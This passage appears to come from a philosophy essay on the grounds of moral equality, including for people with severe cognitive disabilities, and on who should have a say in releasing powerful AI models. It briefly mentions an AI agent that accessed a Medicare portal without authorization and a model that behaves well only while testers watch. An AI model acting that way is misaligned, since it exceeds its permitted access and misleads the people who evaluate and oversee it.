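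McMahan rejects both reasons. He does not see why what most humans can do should determine how anyone ought to treat Dev. It is also unclear what the human norm is. In criticising a related view about misfortune, McMahan observes that our remotest ancestors may have had minds more like those of today's primates than like ours, and that the species is still evolving. If the norm is an average over the whole history of the species, it will keep changing even if Dev does not. The tie of birth gives reasons only to other humans, so an intelligent, morally sensitive Martian would have reason to respect Ana for her capacities but no similar reason to respect Dev.

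The commissioner is human and is weighing human losses, so nationality should worry her more than the Martian does. If shared birth can justify favouring humans, she might ask why shared nationality cannot justify favouring her compatriots. McMahan thinks nationality is the better candidate for justifying partiality, since people take pride in their nation and rarely in their species. A defender of equal weight therefore needs to explain why partiality should stop at the species and not at a national border.

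The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that racists rarely treat race alone as a reason for unequal treatment, and usually add a claim that people of some race lack a relevant trait. But almost everyone accepts "she is a human being" as a reason, and people often use it against racism. Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall go further. They argue that learning what a human being is includes learning how to treat one, for example that we give humans names and do not eat them, even after they die. On this view, Dev has suffered a misfortune that could have happened to any human, and it does not lower his standing. This is a convincing description of how people think, but a critic can still ask whether they are right to think this way. People who share the concept of a human being also disagree about where it applies, for example to early embryos.

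The same ground makes late abortion harder to defend. A conscious fetus is as human as Dev, so McMahan argues that people who consider every human being inviolable cannot defend late abortion by pointing to the fetus's undeveloped mind. They could turn to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that a fetus has no right to use a woman's body, whatever its moral standing. McMahan replies that this argument also implies that a woman may injure the fetus in a way that causes it lifelong pain, provided that abortion would be permissible, the injury would serve the same purpose, and the fetus would be better off injured than dead. He considers this unacceptable because the injury would harm the adult the fetus later becomes.

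### Sentience and like interests

The Australian utilitarian Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them and whatever their species. A being has interests if it is sentient, meaning that it can feel pleasure or pain. If Ana and Dev each break an arm and it hurts them equally, the two pains count equally, and so would the same pain in a dog.

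Like other utilitarians, Singer largely avoids the objection from degrees. He also treats equality as a rule about how to behave rather than a description of people. The philosopher George Sher objects that Singer still relies on a fact about beings, since he uses sentience to separate people and cows from trees and rocks. Sher is right, but Singer can reply that he uses sentience only to decide whether a being has any interests to weigh.

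Many people cannot accept what the principle implies about animals. Shelly Kagan, for example, imagines a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches and finds it more important to relieve the human's. A utilitarian can answer that a human toothache usually has worse side effects, such as lost sleep before a day's work. That reply covers most real cases, but not those where the side effects are also the same.

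Singer's principle also protects Dev from pain as well as it protects Ana, but it may protect him less from death. Some philosophers who start from interests hold that a being has a strong interest in staying alive only if it can look forward to its future. If Dev cannot, his interest in survival is weaker than Ana's, and a rule that treats like interests alike would let a rescuer save her first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the approach "cold comfort" to defenders of human equality.

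McMahan proposes a different comparison, which he calls equality of fortune. He measures each individual's well-being against what is possible for that individual, much as Kirby measures each person's moral effort against her abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's well-being can range from 0 to 100 and Dev's from 0 to 20. If Ana is at 50 and Dev at 10, they are equally fortunate, because each is at the middle of their own range. A loss of 10 would bring Ana down to 40 per cent of her range and Dev to zero.

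McMahan offers this as a principle of distribution, not a way of weighing losses, but a commissioner who used it to weigh losses would give Dev's much more weight. One drawback is that once Dev reaches 20, he has no claim to anything more, even if Ana is at 90. Another is that nothing restricts the principle to humans, so a mouse halfway up its range would be as fortunate as Ana.

### Relationships of care

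Kittay rejects the assumption, shared by McMahan and Singer, that a being's standing must depend on what goes on in its own mind. She starts from the fact that everyone is some mother's child. No infant survives unless someone else cares for it, and that work makes sense only if the child is worth the effort. Someone who treats Dev as less than an equal therefore also wrongs the person who raised him. On this view, people get their standing from their place in human relationships and from the duties that come with it.

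The argument is weakest for people whom nobody loves. If Dev's standing depends on his relatives' devotion, he could lose it when they die or leave him. Some philosophers who share McMahan's focus on individual capacities accept a limited version of this dependence. On this version, close relatives must treat Dev as an equal, while everyone else only has to respect the relatives' duty. An orphan with severe disabilities would then have hardly any protection. Kittay can answer that an abandoned child is still some mother's child. But then the child's standing rests on the bare fact of human birth rather than on anyone's care, so McMahan's objections to the tie of birth apply again.

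*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's adequately supports its own conclusions about infants with severe cognitive disabilities or infants without supportive families. On this reading, each conclusion rests instead on a prior conviction about who belongs among the moral equals.

Other philosophers ground equality in a capacity to enter relationships, which a child keeps even if nobody takes her in. Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog whose mind is at least as developed, because an adult can raise the baby to be a person, and this changes the meaning of what the baby does. For example, a toddler who stirs an empty pot beside her father is beginning to learn to cook, while a dog that paws at the pot is only playing. They try to extend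 the account to people with severe impairments, but it still excludes anyone who cannot take part in any form of such an activity.

*Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* combines capacity with relationship. It argues that most people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities are persons in their own right, and that any who are not still deserve equal consideration because of their special relation to persons. This covers more people than capacity alone would, but it needs to explain why a beloved dog's relation to its owner does not also entitle the dog to equal consideration.

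There is also a practical reason to treat everyone as an equal that does not depend on settling these disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a proposal for a strong presumption that every human being has full moral status. People tend to underestimate the abilities of anyone with a cognitive disability, and a mistake can be terrible for the person concerned. Carers report that the longer they spend with people who at first seemed unresponsive, the more they discover about those people's interests and moods. The presumption may also help to make itself true, because people who receive speech, touch and attention may develop in response. The case for not grading ordinary adults is similar, but the reason to avoid error is stronger here because Dev cannot correct a mistake about himself. If a perfect test ever proved that he could not respond, though, the presumption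 would no longer help him much.

### The wrong of treating people as inferiors

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni starts with the question of when and why it is wrong to treat someone as an inferior, rather than the usual question of what makes people equal. He finds the wrong in a kind of cruelty, which Galeotti (2018) explains as wrongfully using another person's vulnerability in order to attack or destroy her ability to develop and keep an integral sense of self.

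Sangiovanni's account fits much of what goes wrong in the care of people who cannot speak up for themselves. A nurse who talks about a woman with dementia as if she were not in the room, or dresses her in another resident's clothes, attacks what remains of her sense of who she is. We can see that this is wrong without measuring her rationality. But because the account depends on there being a sense of self to attack, it has less to offer someone who never had one.

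In *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty as the basis of moral equality* (2020), Floris also objects that the account has disturbing implications for how beings with basic moral status relate to one another, and that it may miss some wrongs. The reservoir case may be an example of the second problem. Suppose the commissioner secretly counts each unit that Dev loses as half a unit, and nobody ever finds out. She has not given him equal weight, but she has not humiliated him or damaged his sense of self. Sangiovanni could say that the secret discount expresses contempt even if Dev never learns of it. But if contempt is wrong even when it harms nobody's sense of self, it seems to be wrong because Dev is in fact an equal, which the account was meant to avoid assuming.

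### Waldron's layers

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that a view like Sangiovanni's needs this assumption. *Basic and Relational Equality* (Waldron 2024) makes a similar argument about relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people deal with one another as equals. Waldron finds this ideal attractive but argues that it must still rest on basic equality.

Waldron had set out his own foundation for equality in *One Another's Equals* (2017). It has two parts, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains. Continuous equality means that human beings do not differ in fundamental worth. Distinctive equality adds that humans as a group differ in this respect from other animals. Waldron bases both on several capacities together, including reason, moral agency and love, and considers them over a whole human life. He can therefore treat infancy and dementia as stages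 in the life of someone who has these capacities at other times. He regards profound disability as a tragedy in a life meant for more, and here he relies most on religion. If God created every human being in his own image, then Dev has the same standing whatever Dev can do.

Only the religious layer clearly covers Dev, and many people cannot accept it. Without it, the claim that Dev's life was meant for more looks like another appeal to the species norm. Waldron could reply that nobody has found a secular ground that works, and that many people already hold the beliefs he relies on. That might give a believer good reason to count Dev equally, but it does not help a commissioner who must justify her decision to people of every faith and none.

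### Equality as a commitment

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by no longer looking for a property that makes people equal. Phillips (2024) argues in *When equality needs no justification* that the search has done harm. People have proclaimed natural equality for centuries while excluding others because of their gender, class or race. Phillips does not find this surprising, because once equality rests on a supposed fact about human nature, anyone who wants to exclude a group can claim that the fact is not true of that group. Philosophers who still look for the right property invite people to compare one another in the same way. Phillips also thinks that talk of moral equality makes the progress so far look greater than it is, because people's status as equals depends partly on reducing material inequality.

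McMahan's challenge supports part of her complaint, since a property that philosophers chose to defend human equality put the equality of the most vulnerable humans in doubt. The obvious objection is that a commitment without a justification leaves us with no answer to someone who refuses to make it. But a justification might not persuade him either, so the objection may matter less in practice than it seems to. The harder problem is deciding whom a bare commitment covers. People who commit to everyone's equality still have to decide whether "everyone" includes a seven-month-old fetus or a chimpanzee, and any reason they give starts to look like a ground for equality.

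Paul Sagar, who reviewed Waldron's and Sangiovanni's books together in *Back to basics* (2017), also treats equality as something people practise rather than discover. His book *Basic Equality* argues that the belief that all humans are equals relies on a fictional picture of humanity. People immerse themselves in this fiction through their shared practices, somewhat as they do in a novel, and they have good reason to, because societies that live by it contain less cruelty and injustice. He thinks the fiction deceives nobody, and that people can remain committed to equality once they understand where the commitment comes from.

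Since the picture is one of shared humanity, it covers Dev without requiring him to pass any test. Its weakness is that it depends on results. If a society could reduce cruelty just as well with a fiction that left out people with severe disabilities, Sagar's argument would give no reason to include them. He can plausibly answer that such societies have tended to become crueller, but then Dev's equality depends on that pattern continuing.

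### Sceptics about equality

Others conclude that people are not equals at all. Stan Husi, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, lists four obstacles, as UWM's *Are we truly equal* reports. Three are the familiar problems of significance, degrees and thresholds. The other is that even if everyone had the same amount of one significant trait, such as rationality, people might still differ in another, such as intelligence, and that difference could make them unequal.

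Husi denies that this permits discrimination. He rejects white supremacy because race has nothing to do with moral worth, not because everyone's worth is equal. He also distinguishes having rights from having equal worth, since a person can have certain rights simply because she is a person, however her worth compares with anyone else's.

Uwe Steinhoff, in *Waldron on the "Basic Equality" of Hitler and Schweitzer* (2019), imagines that both men are drowning and only one can be saved. He stipulates that Hitler will never hurt anyone again and that the rescuer does not mean to punish him. He thinks she should still obviously save Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and philanthropist, and concludes that Schweitzer has greater moral worth. One reply draws on Arneson's distinction between earned and unearned worth. Hitler's crimes could lower what he deserves without changing the standing he was born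 with. In any case, the example supports no conclusion about Dev, who has done nothing wrong.

Steinhoff's argument about protection is more relevant to Dev. Waldron suggests that the limits on how others may treat even a terrorist come from basic equality. Steinhoff answers that someone with less worth can still have some, just as a ten-dollar bill has value although a hundred-dollar bill has more. He believes that a cat has no rights and less worth than Schweitzer, but that killing it for fun is still wrong. So someone who denies equality can still forbid cruelty to Dev. But Steinhoff has argued against equal rights as well as equal worth, so he offers Dev less than Husi's distinction does.

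Neither position secures equal weight. A right not to be tortured protects Dev from a sadist, but the commissioner has to choose whose home to flood. A sceptic can hold that she may count Dev's loss for less than Ana's while respecting every right they both have.

### Weight without a say

A person might still need some ability to form and express a view to take part in a decision, but not for her interests to count in it. A baby's pain can count fully in a decision she doesn't understand, but a vote would be useless to her. This distinction would explain why people hesitate to exclude infants from moral concern but not from elections. It would not justify excluding most people with cognitive disabilities from either, since few contemporary philosophers deny that people with mild or moderate disabilities have the relevant capacities.

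Sentience supports only equal weight for similar interests. It doesn't support a say in decisions, since mice are sentient and nobody would give them a vote. Membership of humanity supports equal weight among humans, but it supports a say only if we add that humans are entitled to govern themselves. Care gives others a reason to weigh Dev's interests equally and to listen to those who look after him. Waldron's account supports a say for people who can use one, because reason and moral agency are among the capacities he relies on.

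Sangiovanni's account most directly supports giving people a say in decisions. When a state denied women the vote, it treated them as inferiors, however carefully officials weighed their interests. But leaving a newborn off the electoral register demeans nobody. Phillips's commitment to equality also supports giving people a say, because earlier declarations of equality left some people excluded from politics, among other things.

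Equal authority is harder to apply. A baby cannot govern herself, and she has not consented to her parents' decisions. Locke held that parents have power over a child only because they have a duty to care for her, and only until she can manage her own affairs. The same reasoning could justify a guardian for Dev, but the guardian's authority might last his whole life.

### Speaking for someone who cannot

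A guardian or other proxy can represent a person's interests in a decision she cannot take part in. Scanlon suggests that a trustee should ask which principles the person could reasonably reject if she were able to understand the question. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers propose something closer to a partnership. They compare the trustee to a prosthetic leg, which helps with walking without replacing the walker. The trustee watches what Dev enjoys and avoids, tries things out with him, and helps to build an idea of a good life that is recognisably his.

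The comparison becomes weaker as the trustee does more of the thinking. If Dev shows that he likes being outdoors, a trustee can reasonably oppose a plan that would flood his garden. If he shows nothing that bears on the choice, the trustee has to supply the whole thought, and David Wasserman and McMahan question whether that thought could be Dev's. The trustee may still protect Dev's interests, but this gives Dev weight in the decision without making him a participant in it.

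A proxy can also get those interests wrong, since even devoted relatives may confuse what Dev wants with what they want for him. Suppose he lives alone in the west valley and would lose 40 units of well-being in a flood, while his sister, who is his guardian, lives in the east and would lose 10. If each resident has a vote and she casts both, she can use his vote to send the water towards his house. An independent guardian would have no such motive but would know him less well, and it takes time with Dev to learn what he wants. The commissioner could hear from both and ask each what Dev did or showed that supports their view.

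Dementia adds a conflict between a person's earlier wishes and her present interests. A woman may once have insisted that she would never want to live in a care home, yet now seem content in one. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that her guardian should follow the wishes she formed while she could still direct her life. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected that this could sacrifice the woman who exists now to the values of someone she can no longer remember being. Dresser's concern is hard to set aside if everyone affected is to have equal weight, because the woman as she is now would have to live with the decision.

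Proxies also bring back the question about animals. If a trustee can speak for Dev, another could speak for a chimpanzee, and Scanlon leaves this possibility open. People may find a fellow human easier to understand because they have similar bodies and many of the same needs. That would make a proxy for the chimpanzee less reliable, but it wouldn't make the chimpanzee's interests count for less.

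| Ground | Whom it includes | What it equalises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of humanity | All humans, perhaps including fetuses | Weight among humans | Explaining why species matters |
| Sentience | Every being that can feel | Weight of similar interests | Weaker protection from death for some people |
| Care | People in caring relationships, or able to enter them | Weight, with a hearing for carers | People whom nobody cares for |
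| Wrong of inferior treatment | Beings with a sense of self | Protection from demeaning treatment, including exclusion from a say | Unequal treatment that demeans nobody |
| Waldron's layers | All humans | Weight, and a say for those who can use it | Relies partly on religion |
| Commitment | Whomever people commit themselves to including | Weight and a say | Deciding whom it covers |
| Presumption | All humans, unless a test could rule some out | Treatment as an equal | Depends on uncertainty |

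## Deciding who is affected and whether larger stakes earn more weight

Even with an account of why people are equals, the commissioner at the reservoir still has to decide whose losses to count. That was easy for her because the water could reach only four households. When a developer releases a powerful model, nobody can list in advance everyone it will help or harm, and some people will gain or lose far more than others.

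### The all-affected principle and its rival

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Code of Justinian, a collection of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." This was a rule of private law, and Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, writes that it entered democratic theory in the last several decades.

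The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he immediately saw problems with it. A resident might get to vote on her city's schools but not on its zoning. People who paid more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

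Dahl was writing about governments, but many later versions of the principle also cover companies and individuals. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The project gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if every American voter approved, people in the harmed countries would have no democratic way to influence it. The same problem arises when a company releases a model in one country and people use it worldwide.

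The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people subject to a decision's binding force, such as those a state can punish for breaking its laws. Its defenders start from the idea, found in Locke and Rousseau, that a government's power to command people needs special justification. They are concerned with people being ruled rather than harmed, so the principle fits well with equal authority.

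Under this principle, hardly anyone had a claim to a say in OpenAI's release of Astra, because the company commanded nobody. Americans could claim a say over the American laws that bind the company, and EU citizens over the AI Act, but the nurse in Nairobi could claim neither. Taken literally, the principle gives OpenAI's American staff, who have to follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe, a better claim to influence European law than the nurse has to influence a release that puts her hospital at risk.

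The Australian incident that Rai reported shows how much the two principles can differ. In 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Patients who rely on Medicare bore a risk whether or not they had used an OpenAI product. As subjects of Australian law, they can vote for a parliament that punishes such access. The all-affected principle also gives them a say over how a company in California tests or deploys its agents, which the all-subjected principle does not.

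Warren accepts that the all-subjected principle is tidier but thinks this is because it ignores the many ways people now depend on decisions made elsewhere. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it. This seems right, although the narrower principle is easier to apply, because officials can usually find out whom a law binds but may never learn whom a model has affected.

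Equal weight for interests already covers people whom a decision does not bind, so the dispute is only about who should have a say. Some critics of the all-affected principle would count these people's interests equally without giving them a say. The philosopher Kit Wellman, whose view Hayward (2024) describes in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, grants that people have growing duties to foreigners but thinks they can fulfil them without giving foreigners a vote. Gould (2024) replies in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* that decision makers need to hear from distant people rather than just imagine how they will fare, though this need not always mean giving them a vote.

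### Who is affected depends on what is decided

The all-affected principle has a circularity problem. Suppose that only the households that will be flooded may vote on which valley to flood. The commissioner would have to know the result before she could say who was entitled to vote. Letting both valleys vote solves this only while there are two plans. A third plan might send the water down an old canal and through a village. The villagers had no vote when the choice was between the valleys, so the four households could put the canal on the agenda without them. But someone has to decide who votes on the agenda, and someone else has to decide who makes that decision. Gould warns that this leads to an infinite regress, and that in practice people who already hold power are likely to make these decisions.

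F. G. Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle who belongs to the group that decides, because democracy is a way for an existing group to make decisions. Gustaf Arrhenius answered that a theory can still state an ideal, which real institutions meet more or less closely however they came about. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö endorses this answer and suggests starting with fifteen randomly chosen people, who would select the founders of a constitution.

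The political theorist Robert Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone a decision might affect, whatever its outcome. The villagers in the reservoir case would have had a vote from the start. As Fung and Gray explain, Goodin would let everyone in the world vote, through representatives, on every decision that could affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that the principle then can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of voters.

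The drawback of Goodin's answer is that almost everyone gets a vote on almost everything. Gould objects that local communities would get too little attention and that each of billions of voters would have a minuscule influence, but she allows that the approach might suit global matters such as climate change. The release of a model like Astra is arguably also a global matter, because flaws in widely used software can affect people in any country. For such a release, Goodin's answer gives a vote to few people who shouldn't have one. But a developer also makes thousands of smaller choices, and nearly all of them might affect someone somewhere.

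A threshold would limit how many people count as affected. For Gould, people have a right to democratic input when a decision would seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights, where "basic" means what any human life requires. A patient whose hospital might have to close would clearly qualify, while one whose old insurance claims might leak is a harder case. Someone still has to judge what counts as serious, so the regress remains. But a list of human rights that exists before the decision leaves a developer less room to choose who gets a say.

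The principle also assumes that a particular decision causes the effects, which is not always true. Hayward describes Detroit in the 1970s, when the US Supreme Court generally refused to let school desegregation plans cross district lines unless decisions in one district had caused segregation in another. Much of the segregation came from uncoordinated actions, such as parents looking for the best schools, in a city that public policy had already divided. A hospital's exposure to attack may likewise depend on several developers' models, a supplier that stopped issuing repairs, and its own budget. Asking whom one release affects could then miss people endangered by these factors combined.

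### Choices that belong to one person

*The All-Affected Principle and Immigration* (Carens, 2024) restates an example that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave against the all-affected principle. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect all four, but none of them has a right to a say in it.

One reply is that some choices belong to one person, and that a sensible version of the principle leaves them to her. Warren's explanation is that the point of having a say is to let people govern and develop their own lives, and suitors with a say in whom a woman marries would be using it to govern hers. This is a better explanation than that only she has a stake in such choices. That may be true of what she thinks, but not of whom she marries, since a rejected suitor can be miserable for years. If the size of the stakes decided the matter, enough suitors could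 outvote her.

Carens accepts that the woman in the example has the right to choose whom to marry, but adds that the example leaves out the constraints on her choice. In the United States in the early 1970s, law and custom prevented her from marrying a woman and pressured her to marry someone. Her right to decide by herself does not make the options fair.

A developer has a serious case that releasing a product is not a choice in which everyone affected should have a say. A new restaurant may ruin the café next door, yet few people think the café's owner should have a vote on whether it opens. People can turn down a product, and if everyone affected had to have a say, established companies could use theirs to keep out newcomers. Delay also hurts those who would have benefited. The developer could add that liability law and regulators exist to deal with harm to outsiders, and that these have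 let societies adopt many useful inventions without getting permission from everyone affected.

This case is convincing when a product affects people mainly through other people's free choices. The café owner loses customers, but she had no right to keep them, just as the suitors had no right to a wife. The case is weaker when a product endangers things people have a right to, such as their safety or their medical records. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, regard the freedom to leave as a legitimate form of power for consumers in a well-functioning market. But a patient who was never a customer doesn't have that power. The nurse in Nairobi might never buy anything from OpenAI and still lose the use of her hospital's computers because someone else did.

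A slightly better spelling checker is the developer's own business, while a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws is more like the sulphur gun in Texas. Where a law covers the harm and a court can put it right, the developer could fairly answer that outsiders need protection rather than a say. But an outsider in another country may have no practical way to sue, and compensation can't help people who have died.

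### A say in proportion to stakes

Some affected people have much more to gain or lose than others. Giving equal weight to interests already accounts for this, since a larger loss counts for more. Whether the person facing the larger loss should also have a larger say is a separate question.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think she should. They propose that power in any decision be proportional to people's stakes, which they measure by how much people's lives would go better or worse, not by money or strength of feeling. Under this rule, someone with no stake gets no formal say, and people with equal stakes get equal votes. In their view, this is why one person, one vote suits national elections. The proposal also explains why towns run their own parks. At the reservoir, votes weighted by stake would save the western household, which loses to the majority when votes are equal.

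Their main argument appeals to equal respect. Equal votes seem respectful when everyone has about the same at stake, but they look more like contempt for a minority when a majority with little at stake can ruin it. They also argue from autonomy, since people govern their own lives more fully when they have the most influence over the decisions in which they have the most at stake.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) give an example that supports weighting votes by stakes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have one proposal that matters enormously to them, and each mildly opposes the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted in close enough proportion to stakes, all three pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

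Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions that affect them. In this example the result could be the same, because each person could use all their votes on their own proposal. The results differ when one person has a lot at stake in many decisions. If all three proposals threatened Carla's home, she would have to divide her votes among them under Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, whereas Angell and Huseby would give her a heavily weighted vote on each.

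Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would favour those with more property. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money need not be a large stake, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A billionaire's investment may therefore count for less than a poor community's way of life. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Measuring stakes in money would make this problem much worse, because a developer's investors might own shares in many companies that its model affects.

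Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, agrees that stakes matter but proposes a different arrangement, in which states would for now make international rules by agreement. A state could refuse in good faith to join, but not on irrational grounds or to avoid its share of the burden. For the negotiations to be fair, states would ideally have equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to their populations and major stakes. Christiano admits that in practice bargaining power often depends on wealth.

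This proposal rests on the view that an equal say is fair only if people have roughly equal stakes. *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019) sets out the reasoning. Citizens of a modern state share a world in which the same institutions shape nearly all their fundamental interests, while people in different states share one to a lesser extent. Trade across borders accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others, so an equal vote on trade rules would give too much power to people who depend little on trade.

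On this view, people's stakes have to be roughly equal across all the issues they decide together, not on each one. Someone with little at stake in farm policy may have a lot at stake in hospital policy. A decision about a single AI release offers no such balance. A body that decided on many AI systems over many years might, but only if the same people did not bear most of the risk each time.

### Who would measure the stakes

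Stakes are hard to measure, even with good information. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake by the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes separately for each pair of options, which seems better. A patient's life might depend on whether a developer ever releases a model for medical research, but not on whether it does so on Monday or Friday. Tännsjö's single figure would still give her a very large say over the choice of day.

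Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that being able to measure people's stakes does not remove the need to vote, because officials often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is true of a new road, where the people living beside it plainly have the most at stake, but less true of a powerful AI system, because people disagree about how dangerous it is. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will say that patients waiting for a cure have the most at stake, while someone who thinks it is considerable will say that everyone who might die does, so whoever measures the stakes has already taken a position on whether to release the model.

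Nobody is well placed to judge how large each person's stake is. A developer has reason to find large stakes among its customers and small ones among its critics. People reporting their own stakes would have reason to exaggerate. An independent agency would be more trustworthy, but someone would have to appoint it, and it would need a theory of what makes lives go well. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their principle, which gives people power in proportion to their stakes, depends on a theory of justice. They treat it as a general guideline, so rough categories fixed in advance might be enough. For instance, an agency could give a separate hearing to people whose hospitals or water supply depend on vulnerable software. If it could not defend even rough distinctions in public, equal votes would be the safer choice.

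### Extinction risk and equal stakes

Some AI researchers believe that a sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone. If so, there may be an argument for an equal say that Christiano could accept:

1. An equal say is fair when people have roughly equal stakes.
2. Releasing such a system risks everyone's life.
3. Everyone has one life to lose.
4. So everyone has a roughly equal stake and should have an equal say.

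The third step is true, but people do not lose the same amount when they die. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release carries a 1 per cent risk of immediate human extinction. One person would otherwise live for 60 more years and a second for 10, and the release benefits neither of them. A third person is a patient with one year left, but the release would speed up medical research and give her a 20 per cent chance of living 30 years longer.

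| Person | Expected years without release | Expected years with release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years left | 60 | 59.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 years left | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Patient | 1 | 6.93 | +5.93 |

If the world survives, the patient can expect to live 7 years, and the 1 per cent risk reduces this to 6.93. Measured in years of life, her stake is almost ten times as large as that of the person with 60 years left, and about 59 times that of the person with 10. She would gain from release, while they would lose. At a 10 per cent risk, the first person would lose 6 expected years and the patient would gain 5.3, so their stakes would be similar. The patient would gain years on average at any risk up to 85 per cent.

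A defender of the argument could measure each person's loss as a share of the years that person has left. The first two would then each lose 1 per cent. But this would make the patient's stake even larger, since she would have almost seven times as many years to look forward to.

It might be better to appeal to rights than to years of life. People usually think killing an eighty-year-old is as wrong as killing a twenty-year-old, so the two may have equal claims not to be put at risk of death. The patient has that claim too, and most people think it is stronger than a claim to be saved. This supports an equal say because everyone has the same right to refuse a danger, not because everyone has the same amount to lose. Appealing to rights also brings back the problem that nobody can have a veto over every small risk.

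The table leaves out much that people care about, such as their children or whether humanity continues. A person with ten years left may care about these more than someone with sixty. "Roughly equal" also need not be very strict. National elections give a student and a pensioner the same vote, although the results may affect the student for decades longer. By that standard, the difference between the first two people is probably acceptable, and the patient remains the hard case. The argument shows that nobody's stake is trivial, so no one alive should be left out if the risk is real, but it doesn't show that a dying patient has no more at stake than anyone else.

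### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and lesser decisions about AI could shape the lives of future people, who cannot vote on them. Tännsjö explains why this threatens the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. If our decisions affect future people and they cannot take part, the principle cannot be satisfied. He also does not think it is obviously better to include as many of those affected as possible, because when the people most affected are absent, those who are included may bias the decision in their own favour.

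Tännsjö avoids the problem by denying that major political decisions affect distant generations. He relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after a few centuries none of the people alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose that careless storage of nuclear waste lowers the quality of life three hundred years from now. If the people living then still have lives worth living, the carelessness has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Tännsjö allows that the carelessness may still be wrong, but not because it wrongs them.

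An AI system that hundreds of millions of people use could easily change who is born, so the argument seems to apply, though not to the near future. A five-year-old already exists, whatever a developer decides this year, and she may live with the result for eighty years. Tännsjö allows for ordinary concern for our children and perhaps two or three generations after them. On his view, people who never exist because of extinction are not affected parties. Someone who considers their absence a great loss has to argue that the world would be worse without them.

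Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold these representatives to account. It is also unclear which future people they would represent. One policy might lead to ten billion very happy people, and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy parliament adopts, the people who come to exist will be glad of it. If every possible person had a representative, those representing the eleven billion would outvote those representing the ten billion.

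Weighting the votes by stake helps here, because the happy people have more to gain from existing. But an even larger population with lives barely worth living could still outvote them. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö is willing to accept it but expects that many people won't be. He would rather the present generation tried to find the morally right answer than pretended to count votes from the future.

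Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead hold that everyone's interests should be represented in proportion to their stakes, by someone else if necessary. They would entrust the interests of future generations to the whole electorate, and they reject extra votes for parents. This avoids arguments over who gets the reserved seats, but the voters acting as trustees have interests of their own. The patient with one year left would be voting both on her own survival and on behalf of people who may never exist if the release goes wrong.

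The possible number of future people also makes strict proportionality difficult. If a hundred billion future people had stakes as large as those of the eight billion alive now, the living would get only about 7 per cent of the say. Few would agree to that, and nobody knows how many future people there will be or what they will want. A more modest arrangement would let an independent trustee speak for future people, but not vote, and only on matters that almost any of them would care about, such as whether a decision could ever be reversed.

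## Deciding whether better judgement earns a larger say

A trustee who speaks for future people has to judge what a release would do to them, and so does everyone else who takes part in the decision. Some can judge this better than others. The patient with one year left knows better than anyone what thirty more years would mean to her, but she probably can't tell whether a model's safeguards will hold.

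The best case for giving good judges a larger say starts from equal weight for everyone's interests. Whether a release will harm people depends largely on technical matters, such as whether the model behaves well only while testers are watching it. Few people can assess the evidence, and a mistake may be irreversible. Suppose a flawed model would kill 10,000 people if released, and a panel of specialists would wrongly approve it 3 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a public vote. On average, 200 fewer people would die if the panel decided, and losing one's life is far worse than losing a share of influence.

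### Mill's extra votes and Brennan's exam

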